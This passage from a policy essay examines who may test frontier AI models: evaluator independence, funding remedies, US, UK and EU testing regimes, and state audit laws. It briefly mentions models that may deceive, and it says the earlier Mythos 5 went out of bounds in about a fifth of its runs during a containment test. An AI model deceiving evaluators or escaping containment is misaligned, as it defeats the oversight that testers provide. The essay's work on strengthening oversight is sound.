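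According to a press report that thezvi cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal may be a sign of independence, but a firm whose owners might one day sell it to the company it examines has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with that company. Goodfire's work will mostly help OpenAI's researchers correct faults, which is valuable, but it is more like consulting than an independent check.

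The small number of evaluators makes all these problems harder to solve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, says that few organisations can assess the most advanced models rigorously and securely. OpenAI gave METR and Apollo Research as examples in its 2025 account of its outside testing, and chose both again in November. A company that wants a second opinion on their work has few other evaluators to choose from.

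People in this small field also know one another and move between jobs. An evaluator who hopes to work at OpenAI next year may hesitate to embarrass it now, and one who has just left the company may be examining her former team's work. OpenAI's November protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules are sensible, but in a field of a few dozen organisations, a long cooling-off period may exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

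### Proposed remedies

One fairly easy improvement is to publish evaluators' terms in a standard form. AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI assessment. If every evaluator did this, readers could easily see whether a team had chosen its own subject or accepted the company's. A company would also find it harder to offer each evaluator different terms and favour whoever asked for least. But a voluntary standard can only expose bad terms, and can't require companies to offer better ones.

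Another proposal is to separate the evaluator's income from the company it examines. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could use it to pay evaluators. That body could also assign evaluators to companies, so that no developer could choose a friendly one.

Some of the best evidence for this idea comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked by other inspectors. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution.

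The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the central fund would have achieved without the rechecks. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. Random assignment would work badly with so few evaluators, since Goodfire can't simply take over an investigation that needs Apollo's experience. An independent body could still choose the most suitable evaluator instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

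A common fund would also leave companies in control of access. If OpenAI could still refuse to show an evaluator its training records, the evaluator would have the same reason to avoid offending the company, no matter who paid for the work. The body that assigned evaluators would therefore also need the power to set minimum terms of access. Companies might agree to this if their competitors had to accept the same terms, because none would be alone in exposing its secrets and mistakes.

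Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want auditors to disclose all financial ties to the companies, use standard contracts and observe cooling-off periods for staff moving in either direction between auditor and company. They propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that would check auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies, and the government would approve its standards.

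Their proposal has four *AI Assurance Levels*, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says and mainly draws conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more unpublished information and less trust in the company's statements, and it looks at risks across the whole company.
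- AAL-3 and AAL-4 leave progressively less to trust. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the two highest levels are feasible yet. They also propose giving audits an expiry condition, so that people aren't reassured by a good result for a version of a system that the company has since changed.

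By this measure, the November agreements look like a mix of the first two levels. The evaluators will get a lot of unpublished information, which fits AAL-2, but each will examine a limited subject, and nobody will assess the company as a whole. OpenAI could come closer to AAL-2 by letting an evaluator check how managers respond to alerts and decide on releases, which wouldn't require deeper access to its models.

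Many of the proposal's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know better than most people what evaluators need, but they also have an interest in a larger market for audits, which is one reason to involve people from outside the field in writing the standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public and neglect the harms that affect people most.

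The November agreements deal with misbehaving models and OpenAI's ability to detect them. None covers whether ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice or treats some groups of people worse than others. Even a perfectly independent evaluator inside OpenAI might never examine those questions if its contract covered only a training run. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public scrutiny, and it plans to continue its fully public research and support wider access for other researchers.

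## What do governments and laws say about who may test?

Invited evaluators work on whatever terms a company will accept, but governments can change those terms by law. A government could let its own staff test AI models, require companies to hire outside testers, or give members of the public a right to test. Almost all the rules so far concern government staff or hired testers. Very few would help a journalist who decides to test a chatbot without an invitation, although a European rule about social media suggests how a public right to test might work.

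### The US government's testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with five developers. MeriTalk reports that CAISI announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

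By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public still couldn't use. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified settings. Classified testing is useful for subjects like nuclear weapons, where the people who can recognise a dangerous answer may not be allowed to discuss it elsewhere. But the public can't read classified results, and an agency that tests for threats to national security is unlikely to notice other problems, such as a chatbot's bad advice about asthma.

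CAISI gets to test these models because the companies agreed to it, and President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 kept government testing voluntary. In the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to design a review that works roughly as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models".
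2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is one of them.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model.
4. The government helps the developer choose those partners.

The order rules out using the review to create a compulsory licence. It sets a maximum access period of 30 days, so a developer could offer a week and still take part. R&D World reported that the earlier figure was 90 days.

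The choice of partners could greatly affect who can test software. Anthropic picked the members of Project Glasswing, and most of those named were very large companies. Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If they do, some organisations that Glasswing left out may get help.

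The order does much less for people who want to test the AI models themselves. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws. The order has no exception for good-faith research, although the Justice Department's 2022 policy presumably still protects some of that research.

Officials finished designing the review by 1 August but did not publish it. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had shown the design to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its publication, arguing that secrecy helped the largest companies.

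The complaint seems fair. The government has good reason to hide the hacking test itself, since developers could train their models to do badly on it, but much less reason to hide how a developer applies, how long a decision takes and who will see the model. A small company that doesn't know these things can't plan a release around them the way a company that attended the preview can. The disadvantage is modest while the review is voluntary, but it would grow if large customers began to insist on reviewed models. Publication would also help independent testers, who could see which dangers the government was already checking for.

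### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the British institute

Britain's AISI also depends on developers to let it test their models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving AISI access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic had never before excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. AISI had particular reason to want access because the earlier Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs at the institute in July.

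AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. British officials told the *Financial Times* that they saw a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

Later that month Politico reported that the companies might not have made such decisions alone. Unnamed sources said the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Neither company had answered questions from ITPro when ITPro published its article. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the policy has exceptions or the American authorities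 sometimes finish early enough for AISI to run tests before release.

American officials understandably want to know what a model can do before a foreign government does, especially if it is good at hacking. But when companies release models quickly, a request to test first can prevent anyone else from testing. R&D World cited a median gap of 49 days between a leading company's major releases in the first half of 2026. If American testers took their full 30 days and foreign testers then took four weeks, the testing would last 58 days. A company would probably shorten the second test rather than delay the release. Testers in both countries could avoid this by working at the same time, if the US government allowed it.

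Losing AISI would mean losing more than one extra opinion. AISI has found safety problems that developers then fixed, and it published a detailed account of its own containment failure. If only American officials can test a model before its release, other governments have to accept the American judgement of a product that millions of their citizens may use.

### The European Union's code of practice

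The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to test general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate them on its behalf. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models, which include requesting access to a model, start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

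The EU's AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models but doesn't require the testers to be outsiders. The expectation of outside testing comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. Most of the leading American developers signed the safety chapter in 2025, but Meta refused.

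A company that follows the code has to work with outside evaluators both before and after it releases a model:

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Independent evaluators with expertise in the risk, testing experience and good security, who agree to protect confidential information | Independent evaluators who meet criteria that the company publishes |
| Who selects them | The company | The company |
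| What they get | "Adequate" access, information, computing and time, with at least 20 working days suitable for most tests | Free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| When the company can do without them | The model is about as safe as one already assessed, or an early search finds nobody qualified | The model is about as safe as one already assessed |

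The word "adequate" is open to dispute. The code mentions deep access, including to a model's internal calculations, but requires companies to give it only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk, so the company first decides what access is appropriate, and the EU's AI Office may later disagree. Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels partly to make this less vague.

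The definition of independence is stricter. An evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, and must be free from its control when drawing conclusions. That ought to exclude an evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer, though the code sets no limit on how much a developer may pay. The European Commission has asked experts to help develop more detailed requirements on independence and qualifications.

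The exception for a failed search makes sense in a field with so few evaluators. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If it still finds nobody, it can release the model but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A company that didn't want outside testing could abuse this by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. The think tank interface recommended a similar exception, based on a four-week search, but also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators. A public list of accredited evaluators would make it much harder for a company to claim that none was available.

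For outsiders, the most valuable part of the code is its protection for evaluators who test a model after release. It bars companies from "any legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, which amounts to both safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues asked for. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, put the public at serious risk or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't use it to delay publication by more than 30 working days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would make the danger materially worse. The excerpts OpenAI published from its 2025 standard contract had no such limit.

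This protection covers only evaluators the company has accepted, so it does not protect a researcher whose application OpenAI rejects or one who opens a ChatGPT account and starts testing. The code requires an "adequate number" of evaluators without giving a figure, and it provides no appeal for people the company turns down. It lets small AI developers ask the AI Office for help in meeting these requirements but offers no similar help to small testers.

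It also focuses on large-scale risks. Companies must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; major cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large numbers of people. They must also consider other risks, including discrimination and harm to public mental health, but need to bring in evaluators only for those they identify as risks to society as a whole. A company might therefore never have to bring in evaluators for a hospital chatbot that fails a few hundred patients.

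### Audits in Illinois and California

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year from 2028. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California and New York have similar laws on advanced AI but don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

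Legislators argued about who should be allowed to do the audits. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, complained to a committee that nothing in the bill seemed to stop his next-door neighbour from doing one, according to CNHI. Later amendments require auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm that hires a few AI specialists might therefore qualify more easily than a highly skilled researcher who works alone.

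The developer still chooses the auditor, without needing a state official's approval, and pays for the audit. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but it is less clear that they would prevent it from earning most of its income from the developer. The EU's definition should prevent both. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own auditors before the experiment there, and many of those auditors reported false results.

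An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has complied with its legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan and following it, but doesn't have to test any models. The plan must explain how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor could criticise a company that promised outside tests and never arranged them. But the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An auditor would therefore have no duty to examine how a company tests for biased or unreliable medical advice.

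The company must give the auditor all the documents the auditor reasonably needs, but it may require them to be read on site and forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. Members of the public can report serious AI incidents to the state, but the Act gives them no right to test.

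TechNet, which represents technology companies, objected to making private firms reach "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety. The objection would be stronger if auditors had to declare a model safe. Checking whether a company did what it promised is closer to ordinary auditing, though judging whether its internal controls are good enough is still partly subjective.

California has so far focused more on the testers than on the companies. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to take the required steps, and must consult working groups about standards. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said in his office's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark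 Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, that the organizations must be independent of whoever they assess and that the system is voluntary. The state will decide who qualifies, but companies can choose not to use these organizations.

An early version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to get their models certified. If someone sued over harm caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature dropped this provision. Companies will have less incentive to get assessed, but also less reason to seek the most lenient assessor, and injured people won't find it harder to win in court.

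California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The 2025 version analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) also set minimum standards for AI audits under any state law. BillTrack50 describes the bill, before it became law, as banning auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it and providing a way to report auditors for misconduct.

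The two states' approaches could complement each other. Illinois will require companies to hire auditors but won't check the auditors first. California plans to do such checks, though it won't require the largest developers to hire an auditor. The Illinois Act doesn't prevent a developer there from choosing an auditor that California has registered, which would be an easy way to show that the auditor was competent.

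Companies have made similar promises at the federal level. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor after a bad report would be breaking the law in Illinois, but under the accord it would risk only embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

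### Researchers' right to social media data

None of these rules lets researchers choose what to study, apply to someone other than the company, and get access even if the company objects. The EU's Digital Services Act allows this for the largest online platforms, such as Facebook, TikTok and X. Approved researchers can obtain internal data to study risks to society, such as how a platform's recommendations affect teenagers.

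An applicant must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. She must also say who funds her work, show that she needs the data and can protect it, and make her results available to the public for free. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether she qualifies. For many of the biggest platforms, that country is Ireland. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision.

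This procedure opened only in October 2025. A simpler rule on data that anyone can already see on a platform, such as public posts, has been in force for longer. It also covers researchers at non-profit organisations, but they must apply to the platform itself, which has caused problems. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok made researchers go through burdensome procedures and often left them with incomplete or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

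The EU's code on AI could have the same problem, because it also lets companies handle applications. Publishing criteria doesn't help much if a company can apply them slowly or grudgingly. A legal right can also take a long time to enforce. The Commission fined X about two years after opening formal proceedings, and by then researchers had missed the chance to study several elections as they happened. Companies replace AI models quickly, so a tester who waited two years for access would probably find that the model she wanted to test was no longer in use.

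The requirement to belong to a research organisation would exclude many AI testers, such as Reid Southen and most journalists. The requirement is easier to justify for platforms' internal data, which may include private information about millions of people, than for a chatbot that anyone can already use. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed only an account that OpenAI didn't close to test ChatGPT Health. A right to do such testing wouldn't require companies to hand over data or grant new access, so a regulator would have little reason to vet each researcher in advance.

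Before approving someone to test a model with its safeguards removed, a regulator would have to check the tester's security and containment as well as her independence. Few regulators have staff who could do that. CAISI and AISI do, but neither has the legal power to make a company give anyone access.
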